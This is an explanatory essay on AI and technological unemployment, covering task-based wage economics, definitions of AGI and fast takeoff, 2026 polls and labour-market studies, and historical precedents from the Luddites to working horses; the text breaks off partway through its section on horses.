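# Whether AI Could Prevent Job Loss and Loss of Meaning, and How Fears of Automation Differ from the Effects of Rapid AI Progress

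## What do job loss, loss of meaning and a fast takeoff mean here?

Technological unemployment is lasting unemployment caused by machines doing work people were once paid to do. It differs from the gap between jobs when one employer closes and another is hiring. This fear is about as old as the factory and was never only about money. The economist Stevenson observes in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World* that the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, fought over status and control as much as over pay. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived and widened the fear because software now does mental work, while earlier machines mostly did manual work.

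AI also differs from a power loom in that people could ask it to look after the workers it displaces, which seems to offer a way to prevent the harm. A capable, well-intentioned AI might protect their jobs, or failing that their incomes, or find them something else worth doing. Some writers doubt that even such an AI could manage this. Others think that people who fear job loss underestimate the change, because AI that improved fast enough would disrupt much more than employment.

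### Tasks, jobs and wages

Economists who study automation treat a job as a bundle of tasks, and automation as the switch of a task from human labour to machines. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) uses economists as an example. O\*NET, a US database of occupations, lists teaching among their main tasks. Teaching includes recalling theories, preparing slides, answering questions, grading problem sets and judging from students' faces whether they have understood. Software might take over the grading long before it could do the rest, and the economist would keep the job with a different mix of work. The job disappears only when so little work remains that no employer finds it worth hiring a person to do it.

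Automation affects wages in two opposing ways. The displacement effect lowers them because machines take over some tasks and people compete for the fewer that are left. The productivity effect raises them because machines make the economy richer, which increases demand for the tasks that still need people. For example, a law firm whose software searches documents needs fewer junior staff for searching, but its services get cheaper, clients buy more of them, and the firm may want more people to argue in court. *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, says that demand for labour falls when the displacement effect is larger than the productivity effect and rises when it is smaller. New technology also creates new jobs, which adds to the demand.

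According to the same digest, automation always lowers the labour share, the fraction of total income that workers receive as wages, whether wages rise or fall. Wages can rise while the labour share falls because the average wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per worker. Suppose output per worker is $100,000 and the labour share is 60%, so the average wage is $60,000. Automation then cuts the labour share to 50%. If output per worker rises to $130,000, the average wage rises to $65,000, but if output rises only to $110,000, the wage falls to $55,000. Output per worker would have to reach $120,000 to keep the average wage at $60,000.

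Britain was near the break-even point between 1760 and 1840, a period economic historians call the Engels' pause. Output per head grew, but the labour share fell and real wages barely moved. The gains reached workers later, but Stevenson points out that the typical person born when the new machinery was taking off had finished working before it benefited people like them.

Job loss can do harm even when it is temporary. In *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, Marinescu expects that even if AI only moves workers from offices into physical work, they will face the long unemployment and lower earnings that usually follow such moves. Automation can also harm workers without causing unemployment. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages fall until employers hire everyone, so the damage from automation is a collapse in pay. In a real economy, some of that collapse would probably turn into unemployment,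 because there are minimum wages and some people would refuse very low pay.

Economists call the belief that there is only a fixed amount of work to go round the "lump of labour fallacy". But *The economics of transformative AI*, a talk posted on the forum LessWrong, stresses that no economic law says technology must create jobs. Korinek and Suh give a reason for caution about new jobs. Writing prompts for AI systems is a new occupation, but it consists of old tasks: deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result, judging it and trying again. If machines can do those tasks, a new job that combines them won't protect workers from automation.

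How much people earn from the tasks left to them depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Formally, it is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by one percent. In a restaurant, for example, every meal needs cooking and serving, so a hundred times as much cooking helps little if one waiter carries all the plates. If cooking and serving count equally and the elasticity between them is one half, the formula economists commonly use gives not quite twice as many meals for a hundredfold rise in cooking with serving unchanged. Even unlimited cooking could not more than double the number of meals. With an elasticity of two, the same hundredfold rise would give about thirty times as many.

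When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, each task is needed. Serving is a weak link that limits total output however much of the other task gets done, and the waiter can ask for a good wage. Korinek and Suh assume an elasticity below one between the small tasks that make up work, and economists use task models to turn that assumption into equations for wages. The assumption is the main reason wages might rise for a long time while machines take over one task after another. It also makes wages depend heavily on whether people keep doing the last few tasks.

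### AGI, transformative AI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every economically valuable task people do. *We Won't be Missed*, by the Yale economist Restrepo (2025), defines it as the knowledge of how to turn compute (computing power) into any kind of useful work, including physical work done by computer-controlled machinery. Under this definition, AGI could exist for years while many people kept their jobs, because replacing a particular worker may take so much compute that employing the worker remains cheaper.

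People use the term AGI more loosely in public. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. The claim was premature by the economists' definition. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's own debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

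The term "transformative AI" defines AI by its effects. Karnofsky introduced it in 2016 for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, to mean AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), from Stanford, adds that this transition would take much less time than those revolutions did. AI could be transformative despite large gaps in its abilities if it did enough of the world's science and office work. An AGI might transform little at first if it cost too much to run. Economists do not always separate capability from effect. In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek asked their contributors to picture millions of systems at or above the level of the brightest human minds,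 each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person.

That picture is already close to superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines this as a mind that thinks far better than people in "virtually all domains of interest", a definition quoted in the expert survey *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). Restrepo includes in his own definition that an AI would reach this level by improving itself. It is clearer to separate how capable an AI is from how it became that capable and how long that took.

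A fast takeoff here means that AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it within months or a few years. *Superintelligence 6*, an online summary of part of Bostrom's book, gives his stricter scale, in which a "fast" takeoff lasts minutes to days, a "moderate" one months or years, and a "slow" one decades or centuries. The looser meaning is more useful for questions about work, because a labour market could hardly adjust any better in eighteen months than in a few days.

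The most likely route to a fast takeoff is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Its successors would be better still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. They describe a loop in which AI systems do more of the research, which produces better systems that serve as a larger and faster research workforce.

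Part of that loop is already running. At the AI company Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues judge that the resulting productivity gains were not yet large enough to set off an explosion, though they were probably getting close. Ord also counts a loop as self-improvement if it speeds progress up by a fixed multiple or fizzles out. He notes that recent models of this loop mostly cover AI needing less computing power to run, so that the same chips support more AI workers, and leave out AI becoming more intelligent. He calls this increase in AI workers a labour explosion. That alone could have a large effect on wages. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level, if it needs as much computing power to run as today's AI, one leading developer's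 chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers.

Speed matters because workers take years to retrain, move or retire, and schools, tax systems and social norms change no faster. If AI went from helping with an occupation to doing all of it within months, people would not have the time to adjust that earlier generations had.

### What a person loses with a job

Besides income, Stevenson lists structure, social identity and purpose among the things a job provides. To see what AI could protect, it helps to sort the losses into income, an occupation that fills and orders the day, and being needed. Being needed here means that the world would lose something of value if the person stopped contributing.

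Income, work and a sense of purpose don't always go together. A pensioner has an income without a job, and people can be busy all day without feeling that their work has a purpose. In the mid-twentieth century, washing machines and vacuum cleaners took over the heaviest housework, but standards of cleanliness rose too, and American mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework in 1965. According to Stevenson, many of them felt that this work no longer served any compelling purpose, which the writer Betty Friedan called "the problem that has no name". These women no longer felt needed enough, although their children still needed them, and it is also possible to feel needed without being needed.

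Restrepo describes a future in which people keep their incomes and occupations but are no longer needed. In his model of an economy with AGI, people can go on working, and their total wages are higher than before, provided that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If half the population stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the AGI economy, he writes, "we would not be missed". His test applies to workers as a group, since one cashier who quits is easy to replace even now, while losing all cashiers would be a serious problem. Philosophers also distinguish other kinds of redundancy.

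Loss of meaning is the loss of a structured day and of being needed, across a person's whole life and not only at work. Parents, unpaid carers and friends are needed too, so someone who loses a job loses one source of meaning but may keep others. Loss of meaning also differs from unhappiness, because a person can be comfortable and satisfied and still think that nothing they do matters.

### Unable in practice, unable in principle

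The claim that a well-meaning AI could not prevent these losses can mean that it would be unable to in practice, because it lacks the authority or because competition overrides it. For example, an AI that advises a company might conclude that replacing the call-centre staff would do more harm than good. The managers can ignore the advice. If they take it, a rival that automates can undercut them, and the staff lose their jobs a year later anyway. Only a body with power over all the competitors, in most cases a government, could prevent this. Korinek and Suh consider such policies. A society might reserve some work for people, as it may wish to do with priests and judges, or it might slow automation down, which in their model can bring workers significant gains while the economy gives up a growing fraction of its output.

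Only this practical kind of failure threatens income. Money from a public fund buys the same groceries as money from an employer, and Marinescu argues that large productivity gains would make lost wages easier to replace. Study, sport and volunteering can also replace the daily routine that work provides, though this is harder to arrange.

An AI may be unable, even in principle, to ensure that people are needed. A person is needed only if something of value would be lost if they stopped working. An AI that could do whatever people do, and cared how things turned out, would step in before anything was lost. It could promise to leave certain tasks to people, but then their work would matter only because the AI had decided to let it matter. Greater authority or intelligence would not help, because the problem arises from the AI being both capable and well-meaning. The philosopher John Danaher,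 whose work Marinescu summarises, describes a related "severance problem", in which AI does the work, so what people do no longer affects what happens in the world and their sense of achievement suffers.

The argument's weak point is the word "everything". Some acts are valuable because a particular person does them. A machine could perform the same actions as a friend visiting someone in hospital, but it would not provide the same good, so the friend would still be needed.

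## What do people fear from AI at work, and what has it done to jobs so far?

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll from March, found that seven in ten expected this. A mid-May poll of 2,064 adults by CBS News (2026) and YouGov also found that a majority thought AI would take away US jobs. The two polls conflict on age. Quinnipiac found Generation Z, the youngest adults, most pessimistic, while CBS News found young people somewhat less likely than older people to expect fewer jobs, perhaps because young people know the technology better.

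### Where job loss ranks among the fears

Job loss is the most common fear when pollsters offer a list of possible harms from AI. Anthropic (2026) reported in June on the first wave of a survey series called the Public Record, in which 64% of Americans said they feared that AI would cause job losses, the most common fear in every state. YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and older online in November and December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking*. The second most common fear, at 56%, was "cognitive dependency", the worry that people who rely on AI will become unable to think without it.

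A Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), adds that respondents rated their worry about each of 20 harms. Misinformation came third at 52%, followed by criminal use and mass surveillance. Far fewer people worried about AI acting on its own.

Anthropic interviewed more than 80,000 users of its AI system Claude in 159 countries, and their biggest concern was AI's unreliability, ahead of job loss, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Unreliability Top Concern Among Users, Reveals Anthropic Study*. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) reports that fear for jobs was stronger among people in occupations more exposed to AI, people early in their careers, and people whose work AI had sped up most. This makes it hard to attribute the fear to ignorance of the technology.

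In a September 2026 poll, about eight in ten US adults said that protecting workers should be an "extremely" or "very" important aim of the government's approach to AI, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only about half said so of technological innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

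Respondents rated each aim separately, so nobody had to choose between jobs and control. The Public Record asked about worries and AP-NORC about government priorities, so the two results cannot show whether fear of losing control grew during 2026. Ortutay and Sanders, however, describe it as a more pressing concern than it used to be. One person they spoke to, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, still worried most about jobs, including his own. He pictured driverless trucks running on the interstate day and night.

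Many people also object to the pace of change. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 63% and 2% in February, and YouGov (2026) found 71% and 2% in early May. Yet general unease barely changed over a year of very fast progress in AI. In late June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel, and 52% said more concerned than excited, compared with 50% a year earlier. Only 9% were more excited than concerned.

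### What people expect AI to do to their own jobs

A person can expect AI to cut jobs in general and still feel safe in their own. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked US adults and Anthropic staff mostly the same questions. Over half of the staff thought AI could handle at least 80% of their current work by 2030, but only 5% of US workers thought so about their own jobs. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the samples as 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, surveyed in August 2026. It reports that, on average, US workers thought AI would be able to cover 28% of their working time by 2030, while the staff thought 75%.

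In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues therefore attribute the disagreement mainly to different beliefs about what AI will be able to do. Anthropic's staff are not neutral judges, since they work for a company that sells AI and many do work, such as programming, that AI already does well. But they have also watched the technology more closely than almost anyone. If they are right about its progress, the public should, by its own reasoning, be more worried than it is.

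None of these surveys reports whether people fear losing their purpose. The closest fear they cover is cognitive dependency, but someone could keep a meaningful job and still forget how to write a letter unaided. The polls are therefore good evidence that people fear for jobs, but they provide little evidence of how many fear losing meaning in their lives. Pollsters may have missed a common fear by not asking about it, or the fear may be more common among writers than among other workers.

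### Two earlier alarms

The British economist John Maynard Keynes made the phrase "technological unemployment" famous in his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. He expected the problem to pass once people found new uses for the labour that machines saved. He predicted that within a hundred years living standards in the richer countries would be four to eight times higher, and that people might work fifteen hours a week. But he feared that leisure would bring something like a general nervous breakdown once people no longer had to struggle for a living, and he pointed to wealthy wives who had lost their traditional tasks and found nothing to replace them.

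Mass unemployment followed almost at once. About a quarter of the US labour force was out of work in 1933, but most economists blame bank failures and a collapse in spending, and the jobs came back by the Second World War. Income per head in Britain and the United States has since grown by an amount within the range Keynes forecast, but working hours have not fallen as far as he expected. A full-time job still takes around forty hours a week because people used most of the gains to buy more and only some of them to work less, so his fear about leisure has never been properly tested.

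The second alarm came in the United States in the early 1960s, when factories were installing automatic machinery and offices their first computers. Unemployment reached about 7% in 1961. President Kennedy said the major domestic challenge of the decade was to keep people employed while automation replaced them. In 1964 a group of academics and activists, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, warned President Johnson that computers and automatic machines would soon produce almost unlimited output with few workers, and asked for a guaranteed income. A national commission reporting to Congress and the president concluded in 1966 that technology destroys particular jobs but that slow growth in demand explained the high unemployment. By then, after a tax cut and a rise in military spending, unemployment had fallen below 4%, and it stayed there until the end of the decade.

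Workers in some trades did suffer. The number of US coal miners fell from more than 400,000 in 1950 to under 200,000 in 1960 as machines took over the digging, and mining towns declined. But total employment kept growing. Around both 1930 and 1960, people blamed machines for unemployment that had mostly come from a slump, so it makes sense to check for other causes now. The two cases are weaker evidence about what AI will do, because the machines of those years left most mental work to people, who could move into it. Both earlier alarms also followed a rise in unemployment, whereas the present one has spread while unemployment is low.

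### Employment in late 2026

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation. The unemployment rate still fell slightly, to 4.0%. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) explains that the rate fell because the labour force, made up of people who have a job or are looking for one, shrank by about 178,000 that month. It had shrunk by a million over the year.

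A low unemployment rate can therefore hide people who have stopped looking for work. In a labour force of 100 with five people unemployed, the rate drops from 5% to about 4% if one of the five gives up the search, although nobody has found a job. Carl Weinberg, an economist whom Rainey quotes, thinks employers cannot find people to hire because nearly everyone who wants a job has one. But a severe shortage of workers would normally push wages up faster than prices, and over the year hourly wages rose 3% while prices rose 3.7%. Still, retirement and lower immigration can shrink a labour force without AI, and the national totals show no sign of machines putting people out of work on a large scale.

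AI has added to those totals most clearly in construction. Goldman Sachs economists estimate that construction employment tied to data centres has run 319,000 jobs above trend since 2022 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Most of this work ends when the buildings are finished.

### Why layoffs blamed on AI are weak evidence

The same Goldman economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. US employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month, so even if AI caused every layoff attributed to it, those layoffs would make up about a third of one percent of the total.

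It is also unsafe to assume that AI caused these job losses. Companies have an incentive to blame AI for layoffs, because that sounds modern to investors, while blaming falling sales sounds weak. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who argues that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do the jobs that firms were cutting. A company can also blame AI honestly without having automated anything. If it dismisses 500 people to pay for chips, they have lost their jobs because of AI even though no software does their work. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks announced job cuts, has said that AI is taking the money for the roles whether or not it is replacing the roles themselves.

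The monthly figures are another reason for doubt. According to Challenger's firm, employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026, about 40% of all cuts that month. In October they blamed it for 1,265, which was 97% fewer and the lowest number of the year. AI's ability to replace workers did not fall that much over the summer, and business use of it was still rising. The swing must reflect the timing of a few big announcements, or changes in what executives chose to say.

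In other respects the count is too low, because it leaves out companies that quietly stopped hiring, withdrew a vacancy or let a team shrink as people left. Goldman's model, which is meant to allow for more than announced cuts, put the net loss in industries affected by AI at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June 2026, roughly twice the average count of AI layoffs. Goldman sees the effect in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Industries that use more AI tend to have weaker payroll growth and higher unemployment, though an industry can adopt AI and shrink for unrelated reasons. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, is sceptical of the link because there is still little evidence that generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) has made workplaces more productive.

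Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that people who lose a job to AI take about five weeks longer to find a new one, and that those aged 35 and older are hurt most. A small number of layoffs can therefore do serious damage to those laid off while barely changing national statistics.

### Fewer openings for the young

If AI reduces employment mainly because companies hire less, a count of layoffs will miss most of the effect. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US tried to measure the missing hires by comparing US white-collar employment with its 2005–2019 growth trend. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports their result: the US had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million the trend would have produced. White-collar employment has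 fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

A gap measured this way is reliable only if the trend it is compared with is reliable. Companies hired unusually many office workers during the pandemic and later cut back, and higher interest rates made expansion more expensive. The researchers accept that both may explain part of the shortfall. They also report more direct evidence of a link to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job postings open to beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while in the wider economy that share hardly changed.

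*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025; revised August 2026) is the most influential study of AI and young workers. It uses records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of US workers up to June 2026. The study groups occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks AI can help with or perform, and tracks employment in each group by age. It found no general loss of jobs. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed ones, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no similar gap.

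The 19% is the gap between young people's employment in more and less exposed occupations, not a fall in employment. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a note by the same economists (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), reported that since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, employment of young people had fallen about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grown about 10% in the less exposed ones. If employment in each group is set at 100 in November 2022, the first group fell to 89 and the second rose to 110, and 89 is 19% below 110. Nearly half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Some of that growth may consist of people who would otherwise have become junior programmers or customer service agents. If so, the gap overstates how many young people lost the chance to work at all.

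Several details are consistent with AI being a cause. Employers hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people use it to help them do the tasks themselves. Employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which AI reproduces well, and rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge from practice. The gap also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and account for interest rates and remote work.

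Other details count against it. The gap shrinks when the economists account for education, and some of the occupations had begun to diverge before generative AI was widely used. The pattern is stronger in the ADP records than in national surveys, and estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring depend heavily on how they are calculated. The economists call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. SIEPR (2026), an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar declines in hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain since 2022. That timing fits both explanations, because interest rates began to rise sharply in the year ChatGPT was released.

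### Studies that find little or no effect

Data from Denmark allow a closer look at whether the companies using AI are the ones hiring fewer young people. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The survey covered eleven occupations that AI chatbots should affect early, such as accountants, software developers, journalists and office clerks. They linked the answers to official records of everyone's earnings and hours. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes over time between groups. If chatbot users' pay rose 5% after ChatGPT's release and similar non-users' pay also rose 5%, the estimated effect of the chatbot is zero.

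Two years after ChatGPT's release, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that chatbots' average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and they could rule out effects larger than 2% in either direction. Many workers were nonetheless using chatbots. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained staff, 93% of workers had used one for work and 28% did so daily. Of all chatbot users, 85% spent the time they saved on other tasks in the same job. Some also had new tasks, such as checking what the AI had written.

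Denmark had the same decline in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI as the United States. But the decline was no steeper at workplaces that had adopted chatbots than at those that had not, even among workers early in their careers. This is the strongest evidence against the simplest explanation, that firms stop hiring juniors because an AI system does their work.

The Danish evidence does not rule out harm to workers from AI. If chatbots made a whole occupation's services cheaper and reduced demand for everyone in it, users and non-users would lose equally, and comparing them would not reveal the loss. A firm might also hire less now because it expects to use AI next year. The Danish records end in December 2024, before AI systems could work on their own for hours at a time.

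Fairlie and Wu used newer data to examine US unemployment in June, July and August 2026 among people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer, when each year's graduates look for work, so they compared 2026 with earlier summers. Unemployment did not jump above its level in those summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Ordinary unemployment figures leave out people who want a job but have not been searching. When Fairlie and Wu included such graduates, the rate was nearly two points higher, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

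Fairlie and Wu's finding of no significant increase doesn't rule out a modest one, because a monthly household survey includes rather few recent graduates. Their results are also compatible with the payroll study. A graduate who fails to get a programming job and works in a shop counts as employed for Fairlie and Wu, but adds to the gap between occupations that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure. If both studies are right, AI or something else has narrowed young people's choice of occupation without yet leaving many more of them jobless. That is a loss to someone who trained for years, and it may last, because people who don't get a first professional job don't gain the experience that leads to the next one.

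The Budget Lab at Yale University has tracked a wider measure, the mix of occupations across the whole US workforce. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of people in the most vulnerable occupations should fall. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the mix was broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, until about August 2025. Such a broad measure would show mass displacement but could easily miss a problem confined to 22-year-olds in a few occupations.

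Based on these studies, large effects on total employment up to mid-2026 are very unlikely, and a moderate effect on the hiring of young office workers is plausible. It is unclear how much of that effect is due to AI. Fairlie and Wu list at least four recent papers that find harm in exposed occupations and four that find little harm or favour other explanations.

### Present systems and far more capable ones

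These effects are small partly because many employers have only begun to use AI. In the US Census Bureau's survey, which Goldman cites, 25% of business establishments were using it in late 2026. The share was above 60% among computing and publishing firms, and growth had slowed among businesses with fewer than ten staff. Individual workers adopted AI faster. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that daily use at work rose from 15% to 23% between April and November 2025. But daily use does not necessarily change how many people an employer needs, because that usually takes a decision to reorganise the work.

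Employers may also be delaying layoffs. Goldman's economists found that companies have tended to wait for recessions to lay off workers because of automation (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The bank expects another year of little hiring or firing (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). If employers are waiting for a recession, we will learn more about AI's effect on jobs from the first one with capable AI than we have from several years of steady growth.

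Evidence about AI that does part of a job may not carry over to AI that does all of it. Suppose a Danish office worker divides a forty-hour week equally among five tasks. A chatbot takes over one of them, and the worker spends the eight hours saved on the other four. If there is enough demand for the remaining work, the same can happen when AI takes over the second, third and fourth tasks. Pay and hours could stay level throughout, and a study like Humlum and Vestergaard's would correctly find no effect each time. When AI takes over the fifth task, the job has no other work for the worker to move to. The earlier results would be the same whether that was one year away or fifty.

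For this reason, low unemployment in 2026 and the recovery after 1961 are poor guides to what AGI would do. The data are much more useful for showing how far AI has progressed. Up to mid-2026, any losses were among young people doing work that textbooks describe, while employment among experienced workers with practical knowledge was steady or rising. If AI becomes able to do the rest of experienced workers' tasks, one early sign should be that the gap Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure spreads to workers in their thirties and forties. If it spread slowly, governments would have years to respond, but in a fast takeoff AI could master the remaining tasks before a yearly survey had recorded the loss of the earlier ones.

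## Why might fast gains in AI make unemployment the wrong thing to fear?

If AI advanced that quickly, there might never be a period of mass unemployment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist best known for warning that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, argued this in *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* (2013). At the time, US unemployment was still above 7% after the financial crisis, and many commentators blamed robots. Yudkowsky argued that people had found other work after past waves of automation, and that only AI that could do nearly all human work would break that pattern. But AI that capable could also improve itself without waiting for businesses to adopt each new version. He concluded that superintelligence would arrive before ordinary AI had crowded people out of the economy, and that it would either make life go very well or kill everyone, neither of which would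 leave an underclass of people who cannot find jobs.

### Hot dogs, buns and the lump of labour

Yudkowsky imagines an economy that produces only hot dogs and buns. Making a hot dog takes two units of labour and making a bun takes one, so 30 units of labour produce ten of each. Then a machine halves the labour needed for each hot dog. Standard economics predicts that some workers will move from hot dogs to buns, and the same 30 units of labour will produce 15 of each. Everyone will still have work, and there will be 50% more food. If people went on eating only ten hot dogs, 20 units of labour would be enough, and a third of the workforce would have nothing to do.

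The prediction of an idle third is an example of the lump of labour fallacy, because people usually buy more of something once it gets cheaper, or spend what they save on something else. Some observers made the same mistake about canals in eighteenth-century England, expecting the country to need far fewer horses because a horse can pull about 50 times as much cargo on a canal as in a cart. According to an online essay, *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, cheaper transport led people to ship so much more that overall demand for horses held steady or grew. Yudkowsky cites farming, which in developed countries went from occupying 95% of the population to 2% over four centuries without leaving the other 93% unemployed.

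Avoiding the fallacy does not prove that new work will always appear, though. Displaced workers need something to make that still requires people, and that customers want more of when the automated product gets cheaper. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes how the British cotton industry had such work and then lost it. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work, and by about 1795 machines had cut this to 300. The cheap yarn needed weaving, so many former spinners took up the handloom, and weavers earned good money from about 1780 to 1800. Then power looms automated weaving too, and handloom weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. The economist David Ricardo, who had told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, changed his mind within two years.

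Yudkowsky accepted that people who lost their jobs might not find new ones, and thought this was happening in 2013. But he doubted that automation was the cause, because there had been no leap in automation in 2008 and people still wanted plenty of work done that the unemployed could do. He suspected other causes, such as tight monetary policy, licensing rules and high effective tax rates on low earners. One commenter objected that computers, unlike earlier machines, were beginning to replace intelligence rather than muscle, and that employers would not hire some people at any wage. The fall in US unemployment by 2019 to its lowest level since the 1960s supported Yudkowsky's view, since automation had continued in the meantime.

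### Fifty years of poor wages

The economist Tyler Cowen disputed the claim that the Industrial Revolution had gone well for workers. In a reply to Yudkowsky, quoted in Mother Jones' *The Robot Revolution Will Not Be a Rerun of the Industrial Revolution*, Cowen said that the new machinery got going in the 1770s or 1780s, but British workers saw no large wage gains until the 1840s. He described this as "over fifty years of labor market problems from automation". Allen (2009), the economic historian who named this period the Engels' pause, estimated that output per worker grew 46% between 1780 and 1840, or about 0.6% a year. Real wages rose only 12% over the same period, or about 0.2% a year, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2019).

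It is less clear that automation was to blame. Crafts (2023), in *Slow real wage growth during the industrial revolution*, found that workers' share of national income changed little, contrary to the usual account of the Engels' pause. Wages grew about as fast as productivity relative to the prices of what employers sold, but more slowly relative to the prices of what workers bought. Technical progress was too modest to raise either measure quickly. If Crafts is right, slow progress hurt Britain more than automation did. Steam-powered machinery also did not spread beyond a few industries, such as textiles and mining, until the 1830s and 1840s, and Britain was at war with France for much of the earlier period.

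Whatever the cause, Cowen's point makes the historical record less reassuring, because workers who found work again did not necessarily earn well. Econlib's *Why should it be different this time?* (2017), a reply to a later version of Cowen's argument, stresses that industrialisation raised living standards permanently, but the gains came too late to help a weaver who died in 1830.

Cowen also expected displaced workers in modern economies to be more likely to leave the labour force than to take any job at any wage, because of welfare benefits and the cost of hiring. A falling participation rate could therefore be a sign of automation even while unemployment stays low. The shrinking US labour force of 2026 might be such a sign, though it has other possible causes.

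Kevin Drum, who wrote the Mother Jones article, thought that waiting fifty years would not help this time, because by then machines would do nearly all the work. Yudkowsky answered that Drum was predicting an effect no one had yet seen. Both can be right, because there is little historical evidence about machines that leave people almost nothing to do, and the nearest case involved workers that were not human.

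### What happened to the horses

For about 150 years people kept finding new work for horses. In early 1830, 29 horse-drawn coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester, and three years after the railway opened only one did. But trains took passengers and freight only as far as the stations, and horses had to take them the rest of the way. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Then the internal combustion engine arrived, and eventually it could do almost everything a horse did. By 1960 the US horse population was 85% below its peak, and in 1966 the economist Wassily Leontief used this collapse to warn of what technology might do to human workers.

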